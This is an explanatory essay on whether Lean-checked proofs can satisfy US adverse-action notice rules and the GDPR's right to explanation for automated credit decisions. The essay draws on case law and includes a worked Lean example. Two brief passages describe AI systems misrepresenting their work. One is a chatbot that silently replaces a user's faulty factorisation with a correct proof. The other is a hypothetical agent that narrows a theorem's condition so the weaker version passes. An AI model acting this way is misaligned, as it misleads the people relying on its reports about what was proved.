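# Can a machine-checked proof count as an explanation to the person affected?

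## What a machine-checked proof establishes about a decision

Banks, benefit agencies and employers leave many decisions about people to software. When they refuse someone, the law often requires them to say why. US credit law requires a lender to state its principal reasons, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in some automated decisions. Formal methods, which apply mathematical proof to software, offer one way to produce such reasons. One program can construct a proof that the refusal follows from the organisation's stated rules and the data on file, and another can check every step. Some designers hold that such a machine-checked proof meets the duty to explain.

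A person who is told why they were refused can catch a wrong figure in their file, learn what to change before applying again, and contest a refusal that broke the rules. Giving reasons also protects people who never complain, because a lender that must put its reasons in writing finds it harder to refuse applicants for their race or sex.

### Rules, derivations and the program that checks them

A formal language is a notation whose grammar and meaning are exact enough for a program to process without ambiguity. A rule in such a language is a statement that a conclusion follows if certain conditions hold. A derivation is a chain of inference steps from rules and facts to a conclusion. Lenders write their policies in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate a policy into the formal language, a translation called the formalisation, before anyone can derive anything from it.

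Lean is a widely used proof assistant, software in which people write formal statements and proofs for a computer to check. It treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an introduction for engineers, explains that just as a number ρ has the type "real number", a proof h of ρ < 1 has the type "ρ < 1". Lean rejects a supposed proof that does not fit its statement, much as an ordinary compiler rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs.

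People seldom write these terms by hand. They write a script of commands called tactics, which Lean runs to build the full term. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the term then goes to the kernel, a small trusted component that checks proofs. A bug in a tactic therefore does little harm, since the kernel rejects the bad term. *What is the kernel?* connects this design with the "de Bruijn criterion", which requires a proof assistant to produce proofs in a small core language. The design helps a person affected by a decision because her adviser can run the exported proof through an independently written checker, without trusting any of the lender's software.

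Kernels can have bugs too. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the developers fixed one in July 2026 that let a malicious program obtain a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports three more ways to prove `False`, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models and the developers fixed in September. All three needed deliberately constructed input. They would matter if a lender tried to forge a proof, though checking it with several kernels guards against most such forgeries. But a proof about a loan application is a few lines of arithmetic, and wrong data or a wrong rule is much more likely to cause trouble than a kernel bug.

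### One refusal with two derivations

Take a lender that refuses credit on either of two grounds:

- R1: the applicant's debt-to-income ratio (the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments) exceeds 0.43.
- R2: the applicant's credit history is under 24 months and her card utilisation (the share of her card limits in use) is over 80%.

The applicant has a ratio of 0.47, a history of 14 months and a utilisation of 85%. Both rules apply to her, so there are two derivations of the same refusal.

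Through R1:

1. Her debt-to-income ratio is 0.47 (fact).
2. 0.47 is greater than 0.43 (arithmetic).
3. Therefore, refuse (R1).

Through R2:

1. Her credit history is 14 months and her utilisation is 85% (facts).
2. 14 is less than 24, and 85 is greater than 80 (arithmetic).
3. Therefore, refuse (R2).

In Lean, with the ratio in hundredths to avoid decimals, the whole thing looks like this:

```lean
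structure Applicant where
  dti         : Nat   -- debt-to-income, in hundredths
  history     : Nat   -- credit history, in months
  utilisation : Nat   -- card utilisation, in per cent

inductive Refuse (a : Applicant) : Prop where
  | r1 : a.dti > 43 → Refuse a
  | r2 : a.history < 24 → a.utilisation > 80 → Refuse a

def applicant : Applicant :=
  { dti := 47, history := 14, utilisation := 85 }

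theorem via_r1 : Refuse applicant := .r1 (by decide)
theorem via_r2 : Refuse applicant := .r2 (by decide) (by decide)

example : via_r1 = via_r2 := rfl
```

The definition of `Refuse` lists the two permitted ways to prove a refusal, and `by decide` makes Lean carry out the comparison. The kernel accepts both theorems and the last line, which states that the two proofs are equal. They are equal because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as the same proof, which its developers call definitional proof irrelevance. The text of the first proof still contains the name `r1`, and a program can find it there. But an applicant who learns only that a valid proof of her refusal exists does not learn which rule it used. The proof through R1 also does not show that R1 was the only ground for refusal.

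Many lenders would run a simpler program, a rule engine that tries the rules in order and stops at the first one that matches. Its log for this applicant might read:

```
load    dti=0.47  history=14  utilisation=85
test    R1: 0.47 > 0.43      true
result  REFUSE (R1)
```

R2 appears nowhere, because the engine never reached it. Suppose the applicant pays off debt until her ratio is 0.40 and applies again a month later, still using as much of her card limits as before. The lender refuses her again, under R2. If the engine had tried R2 first on the original application, it would still have refused her, but the log would have listed R2 as the ground.

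The reasons in a letter can also differ from those in the attached proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT-6 a faulty argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write that argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors. The kernel's acceptance of this proof was no evidence for the user's argument. A lender could likewise attach a valid proof through R1 to a letter that cites R2, or a ground found in neither rule. The checker would still accept the proof because it does not check the letter.

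### What the checker takes as given

A proof holds only relative to its stated rules and facts. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they meant. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalise economics papers, similarly describes a compiled statement as correct "up to its assumed premises".

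A machine-checked proof does not establish that the facts entered into it are true. A clerk typed the line `dti := 47`, or a database supplied it. If the lender counted a loan that the applicant had already repaid, and her true ratio is 41%, the theorem `via_r1` still compiles, because Lean cannot check the entry against her bank statements. Lean rejects a claim only if the wrong number makes it false, and here the wrong number makes a false claim about the applicant provable. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a Lean analysis of a trading card game, therefore overstates the benefit of formal checking when it describes a claim "the machine rejects if any underlying number is mis-entered".

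Errors in the formalisation are harder to notice because they often don't change the verdict in the case at hand. Suppose the programmer omits the utilisation condition from R2. Our applicant is still refused, but so is someone with a 14-month history who uses little of their credit limit, and the written policy does not support that second refusal. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) calls this verdict-preserving unfaithfulness: the encoding is valid and gives the same verdict as the correct one, but is not logically equivalent to it. Testing the formal rules on a few familiar cases will not reliably expose the error.

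Lean's own conventions can introduce a mistake of this sort. Lean sets any number divided by zero equal to zero so that division is always defined. If a programmer writes R1 as "debt payments divided by income exceeds 0.43", every applicant with no income gets a ratio of 0, which is below the limit, and a proof that they pass R1 would be valid.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often formalisation goes wrong by having an AI agent translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. The translations compiled in 87.2% of cases, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the source. Human reviewers confirmed real errors in 54 of the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected. Newer models do much better. With a single older model as judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had translations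 accepted for 83% of the statements, and on closer review only 4 of their 54 rejections were due to the translation. Such errors may therefore be becoming rare where the source text is precise. A credit policy is usually less precise than a textbook. If it requires "stable income", that phrase has no agreed formal definition, so someone at the lender has to choose one.

### Four claims that go by the name of proof

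The proofs discussed so far show that a single decision follows from written rules. The word "proof" is also used for three other claims, and a vendor who advertises "provable" decisions could mean any of them.

If the lender replaces R1 and R2 with a model trained on past loans, there is no written rule from which to derive the refusal. Someone may still be able to prove that an explanation of the model is correct. For instance, they might prove that a ratio of 0.47 together with a 14-month history guarantees a refusal from this model, whatever the other inputs are. That proof shows that a description of the model's behaviour is accurate, but not that the behaviour matches any policy the lender would defend. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) presents its contribution as addressing this gap between verifying a decision and verifying the explanation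 that accompanies it.

A proof can also establish a property of a system for all inputs. Under the lender's rules, for example, nobody with a ratio of at most 0.43 and at least 24 months of history is ever refused. In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie (2026) recounts that Amazon used Lean to prove a property of Cedar, its language for rules about who may do what in a computer system. The proof shows that a rule that forbids always overrides one that permits. Such guarantees are valuable to a regulator, but they do not identify the ground for one person's refusal. The formal version of a guarantee may also cover fewer cases than the original claim. In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) take the textbook inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for all non-negative a and b, and imagine that an AI agent changes the condition to "a and b are at least 1". Lean accepts the narrower theorem.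 A fairness guarantee "for all applicants" could shrink in the same way if its formal version carried an extra condition, such as a positive income, that the public announcement left out.

A proof can also establish which program ran. A lender can publish a cryptographic commitment to its decision program, which fixes the program without disclosing it. It can then supply a zero-knowledge proof that this program produced the refusal from the applicant's data. Such a proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The proof protects the applicant against a lender that quietly applies different rules to different people, but it does not tell her what the rules are, and a program with an absurd or illegal rule would still pass.

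### Proving a refusal and failing to prove an approval

Even under written rules, "the computer could not approve this" can mean three things. The lender may have a proof of refusal, like either of the derivations above. It may have a refutation of approval, which is a proof that the applicant does not qualify. Or it may only have failed to prove approval, in which case it has proved nothing about her. The first two are equivalent only if the rules allow no outcome besides approval and refusal. If the lender can also offer a smaller loan or send the file to a human underwriter, a proof that she does not qualify for the full amount does not prove that the lender must turn her away.

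Lean distinguishes between refuting a statement and failing to decide it. In an example from the Lean Language Reference, a user asks the `decide` command to prove that 1 ≠ 1, and it reports that it has proved the statement false. If its procedure cannot reach an answer, it reports only that it failed. Software built on Lean can lose this distinction. Rashie proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol as a gateway for financial software. It carries out an action only if the kernel proves the action compliant, and labels the action "Refuted" whenever the kernel cannot verify the proof.

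Cedar also refuses by default, but more carefully. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), its authorizer returns "Deny" if any forbidding policy applies or if no permitting policy does. So a denial can rest on a rule or on the absence of one. The system has at least established that absence, since the authorizer always terminates and, according to *Cedar* (2024), gives the same outcome as if it had considered every policy. But Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error during evaluation, so a request can be denied because the one policy that would have permitted it produced an error.

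For a lender, the usual cause will be missing data. Suppose the lender grants credit only when its software can prove that neither R1 nor R2 applies. Another applicant has a ratio of 0.30 and a 14-month history, but the credit bureau has sent no figures for her cards. The software can prove that R1 does not apply. R2 depends on her card utilisation, so the software cannot prove either that it applies or that it doesn't, and it refuses her. A letter citing R2 would give her a false reason, because she was refused only for lack of a card utilisation figure, which she could probably supply the same afternoon. The lender can tell her this only if the software attempts both proofs and records that neither succeeded.

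## The reasons US law requires in an adverse action notice

Under US credit law, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse action notice. The standard for the reasons in that notice is the same whether an underwriter, a rule engine or a learned model made the decision. A proof checker verifies the proof but does not check the notice that comes with it.

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to prohibit discrimination in lending. Congress added a right to reasons in 1976. The Act requires only that the statement of reasons be specific. Most of the detail is in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, administers. The regulation's section on notices is *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, and the CFPB interprets it paragraph by paragraph in its official comments, *Comment for 1002.9*.

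### What the lender sends, and when

An adverse action can be a refusal, the cancellation of an existing account or a worsening of its terms. Refusing to lend roughly the amount requested also counts, unless the applicant accepts a different offer from the lender. So if a lender can prove that an applicant doesn't qualify for $12,000 but offers her $8,000, it owes her reasons only if she doesn't accept the smaller loan.

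The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The written notice must state the action taken, the creditor's name and address, ECOA's ban on discrimination, and the federal agency that oversees the creditor. The lender can either include its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them, and then supply them within 30 days of her request. The first letter may therefore lawfully omit the reasons. A creditor that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can do all of this orally, and a business applicant with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

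A lender that relies on formal methods should be careful with the second option, because it may have to give its reasons as late as three months after the first letter. The regulation requires the reasons the lender actually had, so the lender needs a record of what its program did at the time. It would be easy to run a theorem prover on the applicant's file later and copy the first derivation it finds, but that derivation may not match the reasons for the original refusal.

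If a lender has too little data to decide and the applicant can supply what is missing, the CFPB's comments let the lender either refuse and give incompleteness as the reason, or send a notice of incompleteness that names the missing information and sets a reasonable deadline. Either letter would be truthful for the applicant whom the software refused only because it had no figures for her cards, but the second would be more useful to her.

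The lender may not cite incompleteness if the file already supports a decision. A third applicant's file also lacks his card utilisation, but it shows a debt-to-income ratio of 0.47. R1 is enough to refuse him whatever his card utilisation is, so if the lender refuses him under R1, it must name his debt-to-income ratio. A prover can help here, because a proof of refusal from partial data shows that the missing data could not have changed the outcome.

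### Which reasons are good enough

Paragraph (b)(2) of the section requires the stated reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal reason or reasons for the adverse action. A creditor may not merely give the common explanations that it acted on its "internal standards or policies" or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score on its scoring system.

Both exclusions affect machine-checked proofs. The Lean theorem about our applicant is that her refusal follows from the lender's policy and her data. In a letter, that becomes "our policy required us to refuse you", the first excluded formula. A lender that refuses everyone who scores below 600 on its own scorecard could prove the refusal of an applicant who scored 580 in one step, since 580 is less than 600. The kernel would accept the proof, but the reason would be legally insufficient under the second exclusion. An adequate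 reason has to come from inside the derivation, from the facts about the applicant that the rule tested.

Nine official comments on this paragraph, 9(b)(2)-1 to 9(b)(2)-9, help to settle which facts those are. Comment 2, the most important for automated decisions, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Comment 4 applies this to scoring systems. The creditor may cite only factors that the system scored, and must disclose every one that was a principal reason, even if its connection with repaying a loan is obscure. The comment's example is "age of automobile", which the creditor may not replace with a more plausible reason even though an applicant might find it baffling.

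Comment 1 sets no fixed number of reasons, but it says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A proof from a real credit policy might use thirty facts, all of them necessary if the proof has no superfluous steps. The proof does not rank them, so somebody has to decide which are principal. This is less of a problem in our example, where R1 tests one factor and R2 tests two. A notice of a refusal under R2 should name both factors, since neither alone would have led to a refusal.

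Scoring systems make it harder to say which reasons are principal, because every factor contributes some points. Comment 5 allows various methods and describes two:

- The lender finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed.
- The lender finds the factors on which she fell furthest below the average for all applicants.

The two methods can select different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for her credit history and 20 for her card utilisation. Applicants who only just passed average 30 and 25, so the first method selects credit history, where she is 10 points short rather than 5. All applicants average 28 and 35, so the second method selects utilisation, where she is 15 points short rather than 8. The comment accepts both methods, and any other that gives substantially similar results. Whether methods based on Shapley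 values qualify is open to argument. So even a perfectly accurate account of a scoring system does not always determine one correct list of principal reasons.

The regulation requires little detail about each reason. Under comment 3, the creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" and not tell her that hers was too short. A lender that refused our applicant under R1 could write "debt-to-income ratio" without mentioning her ratio of 47% or its limit of 43%.

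Under comments 6 to 8, the reasons a lender must give depend on how it made the decision. If a person decided by judgement, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed in the applicant's record. If the lender combines a score with human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. An applicant who passes scoring but fails the human review must get the reviewer's reasons, even if the score used the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band and the reviewer then refuses the applicant, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that uses proofs only for its automated stage can't use them to account for an underwriter's refusal. If a single negative factor, such as a past bankruptcy, or a combination of factors leads to automatic denial, as under R1 and R2, comment 8 requires the creditor to name it.

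### A letter that failed

The Senate report on the 1976 amendments gave two main purposes for the notice: to discourage discrimination, and to let applicants improve their credit standing or correct a creditor's mistake. Judge Politz (1983) applied these purposes to a real letter in *Terry S. Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation*, a US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit decision.

Terry Fischl was a 27-year-old homeowner with two sales jobs and an income of about $4,000 a month. In September 1980 he applied to the General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), a car lender, for a $12,000 loan towards a $15,000 BMW. His credit report showed top ratings on his current accounts, but GMAC's credit supervisor judged his credit history too short and too thin because he had never kept up monthly payments as large as those for the BMW. In its form letter, GMAC told him only that "credit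 references are insufficient".

The trial court found this adequate because a similar phrase appeared on a sample checklist for creditors published by the Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote Regulation B. The appeals court reversed. Politz held that the reason was misleading or, at best, too vague. A GMAC employee had conceded at trial that it could cover many things. Fischl couldn't tell from the stated reason how to improve his application, whether his record contained an error, or whether GMAC had discriminated against him. GMAC employees gave him more specific reasons when he called, but the court held that this did not make up for the defective letter.

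His credit report wrongly listed one of his current jobs as a past one and recorded a Sears account in good standing as only a credit inquiry. A missing account is worth finding when a lender considers someone's credit history too thin, but the phrase in GMAC's letter gave him no reason to look for it.

The government had already objected to the same wording in 1979, when the Justice Department obtained a consent judgment that stopped the retailer Montgomery Ward from citing "insufficient credit references" without stating how they were insufficient.

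The opinion is slightly at odds with comment 3. Politz objected that Fischl did not know GMAC's minimum standards and so could not translate its reason into concrete criteria, which suggests that applicants should learn the threshold they missed. But he also relied on the Board's interpretation of the regulation, which already allowed a creditor to give only "length of residence" as a reason. The opinion and the comment are consistent if a creditor must name the right factor at a useful level of detail but may withhold the threshold. On that reading, "debt-to-income ratio" is specific enough, while "insufficient financial profile" would fail for the same reason as GMAC's letter.

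### Reasons that come from a credit report

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when the decision is based wholly or partly on a credit bureau's report. The lender must then tell the applicant so and identify the bureau, so she can ask for her file. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the statute's definition of key factors, which requires them to be listed in order of their effect on the score. ECOA has no such requirement for principal reasons. FCRA's notice duty also covers employers, landlords, insurers and anyone else who takes adverse action based on such a report.

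Key factors explain the credit score, while principal reasons explain the lender's decision. Two late payments might have lowered our applicant's score, while the lender refused her because of her debt-to-income ratio. A letter that listed only the late payments would lead her to fix the wrong problem. Comment 9 therefore provides that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA. Stating only that the lender used a credit report does not satisfy it either. If a lender refuses someone because the report shows overdue debts, it has to give the overdue debts as a reason.

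GMAC had marked the part of its letter about outside information as inapplicable. The trial court accepted this because the report contained nothing bad about Fischl and GMAC had refused him, in a sense, for what was missing from it. Politz rejected this argument too, because the duty to disclose applies to good and bad information alike if the decision was made partly because of it. The same reasoning should cover software that refuses by default. If a program searches a thin credit file for grounds to approve and finds none, it has still relied on the file, so the lender must tell the applicant where the file came from.

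### The refused applicant's log and proofs

The lender's rule engine loaded our applicant's debt-to-income ratio, credit history and card utilisation, and stopped once it found that R1 applied. Its log therefore records only one test, `R1: 0.47 > 0.43`, before the refusal.

If the lender printed the log and posted it to her, it would fail as a notice. It lacks the creditor's name and address, the statement about discrimination and the name of the federal agency. A template can add all of those, but the reason is harder to fix. "R1" is a label for an internal policy, and nothing in the comparison identifies the quantity being compared, so she would have to match 0.47 with the abbreviation `dti` elsewhere in the log and know what it means. The log does contain what the lender needs, because someone who knows the rules can turn the comparison into "debt-to-income ratio", which meets the legal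 requirement for a stated reason.

The lender might consider several other ways to state the reason:

| Reason in the notice | Sufficient? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending policy" | No | The regulation excludes reasons of this kind |
| "A computer-verified proof shows that our rules required this refusal" | No | It also refers only to the lender's own rules |
| "Debt-to-income ratio" | Yes | It names the one factor the engine tested |
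| "Debt-to-income ratio of 47%; our limit is 43%" | Yes | It gives more than the regulation requires |
| "Short credit history and high card utilisation" | No | Both are true of her, but the engine never tested them |

The third row is lawful but may still mislead her. If she pays off debt and applies again, she will get the second refusal, under R2. Both notices would be accurate, but she would have spent a month fixing one of two problems because nobody had told her about the other. The regulation does not require a creditor to keep testing rules once it has grounds to refuse. The hope expressed in the Senate report was that applicants would learn where and how their credit was deficient, and an engine that stops at the first match defeats much of that hope without breaking the law. The lender can easily fix this by having the engine test every rule before it decides. It can then truthfully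 name all three factors, which is within the four that comment 1 treats as useful.

Suppose the lender's compliance team runs a prover on her file a week after the refusal and finds the derivation through R2. The proof is valid and its facts are correct, but a notice based on it would still state a reason the lender never considered, contrary to comment 2. Lean treats the two proofs as equal, but only the one through R1 gives a lawful reason for this refusal.

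The engine loaded her credit history and card utilisation before it tested anything, but that is a weak basis for the lender to claim that it considered them, because it would have refused her whatever the two figures were. Comment 7 also weakens the claim, because it bars a creditor from citing even factors that the creditor scored, if the applicant passed the scoring stage and failed a later one. The lender could still warn her, separately from the statement of reasons, that her card utilisation would count against a new application, since nothing in the section on notices forbids it.

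The log and the proof give her the ratio the engine used, which the law does not require the lender to disclose. Suppose again that the lender counted a repaid loan and her true ratio is 41%. "Debt-to-income ratio" would still accurately describe the factor the engine considered, and comment 3 would still let the lender leave out the figure. From those words alone, she might assume that her debts really were too high. If she saw 0.47, she could compare it with her own records and find the mistake. A notice that includes the values from the derivation would therefore serve the Senate's purpose of correcting errors better than the legal minimum, with almost no extra work for the lender, because the values are already in the log.

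### The position in December 2026

Between 2022 and 2025 the CFPB published guidance on how these requirements apply to learned models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders whose models are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. It stated that these lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. A note added that explanations a lender constructs after the fact only approximate the model, and that the lender must be able to validate them. A proof that an explanation is correct for the model would be one way to do so.

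The second circular, from 2023, concerned vague and inaccurate reasons. The CFPB wrote that if an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would likely be an inadequate reason, even if the lender considered her profession relevant to her future income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would likely have to disclose details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought, not just "purchasing history".

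The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) noted that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026, still listed both as withdrawn.

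The withdrawal of the CFPB's circulars changed less for applicants than it might seem. The 2023 circular stated that such circulars impose no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. Their central points came from the Act, the regulation and the official comments, which all remain in force. A lender that can't find out why its model refused someone still has no exemption. Lenders do have more room to argue about details, such as how closely an approximate explanation must match the model. They have less room than that to argue that vague reasons are enough, because *Fischl* is a court decision and the CFPB cannot withdraw it.

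The 2026 changes to Regulation B left the duty to give reasons in place, and the current comments still contain all nine paragraphs on it. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, the final rule of April 22 took effect on July 21 and made three main changes. It ended ECOA liability for neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group (disparate impact), narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

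The end of disparate impact liability under the amended regulation makes some reasons less useful to the people who receive them. If the history requirement in R2 disadvantages recent immigrants most, notices that cite a short credit history could help reveal that pattern. But the pattern would no longer support a claim under that regulation unless the lender had deliberately used credit history as a proxy for national origin. Cooley points out that state fair lending laws and the federal Fair Housing Act may still impose liability for disparate impact.

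Federal agencies are also enforcing credit law less actively. Morgan Lewis reports that the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025, and Cooley's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)* describes "significantly pared-down" enforcement and supervision in the first half of 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred fair lending examinations. Burlingham's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* adds that the federal banking agencies have made their guidance on how banks manage the risks of their models more flexible. None of this amends the section on notices. An applicant who gets a vague or false reason can still sue, as Fischl did, and ECOA allows her to claim actual damages, punitive damages and her lawyer's fees.

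States are also adding rules. Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on December 2 that, in the rules the state's Department of Law adopted, "financial services" explicitly covers servicing loans and collecting debts. The rules therefore cover companies that deal with borrowers long after a lender has approved the loan.

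## The explanation European law requires of an automated decision

US credit law requires a lender to give reasons when it refuses credit. The GDPR instead lets a person demand an explanation when a program made the decision about her, though she usually has to ask for it. She can ask for more than a list of principal reasons, and the EU's highest court has ruled on the form the explanation must take, which bears on whether a proof could serve as one.

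### Three articles of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so a refusal by our lender's rule engine would qualify. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

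Article 15 gives her access to the personal data that the organisation holds about her. Paragraph (1)(h) adds "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about the decision's significance and envisaged consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to volunteer the same information around the time it obtains her data, but nobody has yet decided anything about her, so the information can only be general. Article 12 requires everything the organisation tells her to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language.

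None of these articles mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Recital 71 does, but recitals only help courts interpret a regulation and are not binding. Academics therefore argued for years about whether a right to such an explanation existed, as SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, have largely ended that argument. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the EU's right "now has content" and that India has no such right.

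### A score that counts as a decision

The earlier judgment is the CJEU's *Case C-634/21* (2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

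SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated OQ's score and that the lender had made the decision. On that view, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation, and the lender probably couldn't have given one, because lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores. The CJEU avoided this result by reading "decision" broadly. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a lender draws this strongly on a score, calculating the score is itself the automated decision, so the agency must provide the information.

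The judgment limits what a lender can explain with a proof. If a lender refuses everyone whose score from an outside agency falls below a cut-off, it can prove a refusal in one step, and that proof contains everything the lender knows. Whatever the applicant wants to understand is in the agency's model. The proof takes her score as given, but under European law the score is itself the decision that someone has to explain.

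### A refused ten-euro phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the CJEU decided on 27 February 2025, concerned what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, found her not creditworthy enough.

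CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, citing trade secrecy, but lost in October 2019. The Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had not enabled CK to understand her score. The agency had told her that it gave certain sociodemographic data about her "equal weighting". Strangely, the score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing.

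She had won, but the agency told her nothing more. When she applied to have the judgment enforced, the City of Vienna turned her down on the ground that the agency had already done enough. She went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which now had to work out exactly what the agency should hand over. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data about CK that went into the factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
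- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its answers.

In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU what makes information "meaningful", whether the information must equip a person to contest the decision in a "real, profound and promising way", and whether the person must be able to verify that the decision was based on what the company told them. It also asked about trade secrets and other people's data. The CJEU held that the company must show such disputed material to an authority or court, which decides how much the person sees.

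The CJEU held that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. It did not adopt the expert's list. It based this reading partly on a comparison of translations of the GDPR. Some language versions of "meaningful" are closer to "useful" or "relevant", while the English and German words can also mean that the information is easy to understand, and the CJEU treated these meanings as complementary. "Procedure" and "principles" come from the Czech and Polish words for "logic". The court's main argument was that someone who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it, so Article 15(1)(h) must give her "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result, however complex the system is.

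The explanation must let the person affected understand which of their personal data the system used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The corresponding passage in the English text of the judgment omits those words, but this makes little difference, since an explanation of the procedure would have to cover how it used the data.

The explanation must cover what was "actually applied". If the Vienna court established that the profile behind CK's refusal differed from the one CK had received, the agency therefore had to explain the difference and how the profile behind the refusal arose. Under the same requirement, as under US law, the lender cannot explain our applicant's refusal with a proof through R2 that it finds only later, because it did not apply R2 to her.

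Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour, advising the CJEU, argued in a September 2024 opinion (available on the legal database BAILII) that CK should be able to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The court's judgment does not repeat this requirement. If the court had adopted it, machine-checked proofs would have had an obvious legal use, because a proof is excellent evidence that a result is consistent with stated rules. It is weaker evidence of a causal link, since the proof through R2 is just as consistent with the rules. The judgment lets a person check her data through the ordinary right of access and leaves disputes over secrecy to authorities and courts. A lender that sends its applicant a checkable proof therefore gives her more than the judgment clearly entitles her to.

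### How far paragraph 59 reaches

Under paragraph 59 of the judgment, neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor "the detailed description of all the steps in automated decision-making" meets the duty to explain, because neither would be sufficiently concise and intelligible.

Both descriptions fit formal proofs. A proof term in Lean is a kind of formula, and a full derivation lists every step. A lender that answers an Article 15 request with only a compiled proof would not comply, however good the proof is.

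But paragraph 59 excludes a description of all the steps because the person may not understand it, and that reason would not apply to every proof. Langenbucher and Bauer's *Explaining Credit Scores* also traces the exclusion to the consumer's need to understand, not to any protection for trade secrets. In ordinary words, the three-step derivation through R1 is "your debt payments take 47% of your income, and we refuse anyone above 43%". That literally describes every step in the inference, but it is concise and almost anyone can follow it, so paragraph 59 is better read as not excluding it. Article 12 also requires plain language, so the Lean proof of the same refusal would fail even though it fits on one line.

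A summary of a long proof should also be acceptable. The CJEU relied on guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities tell organisations to find simple ways to convey the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it. A benefits agency whose proof runs to two hundred steps could state the three or four conditions that decided the case. However, the proof checker does not check whether the agency has selected the right conditions. If the summary names the wrong condition, it misdescribes the procedure actually applied, and the agency cannot defend that error by showing that the proof is sound.

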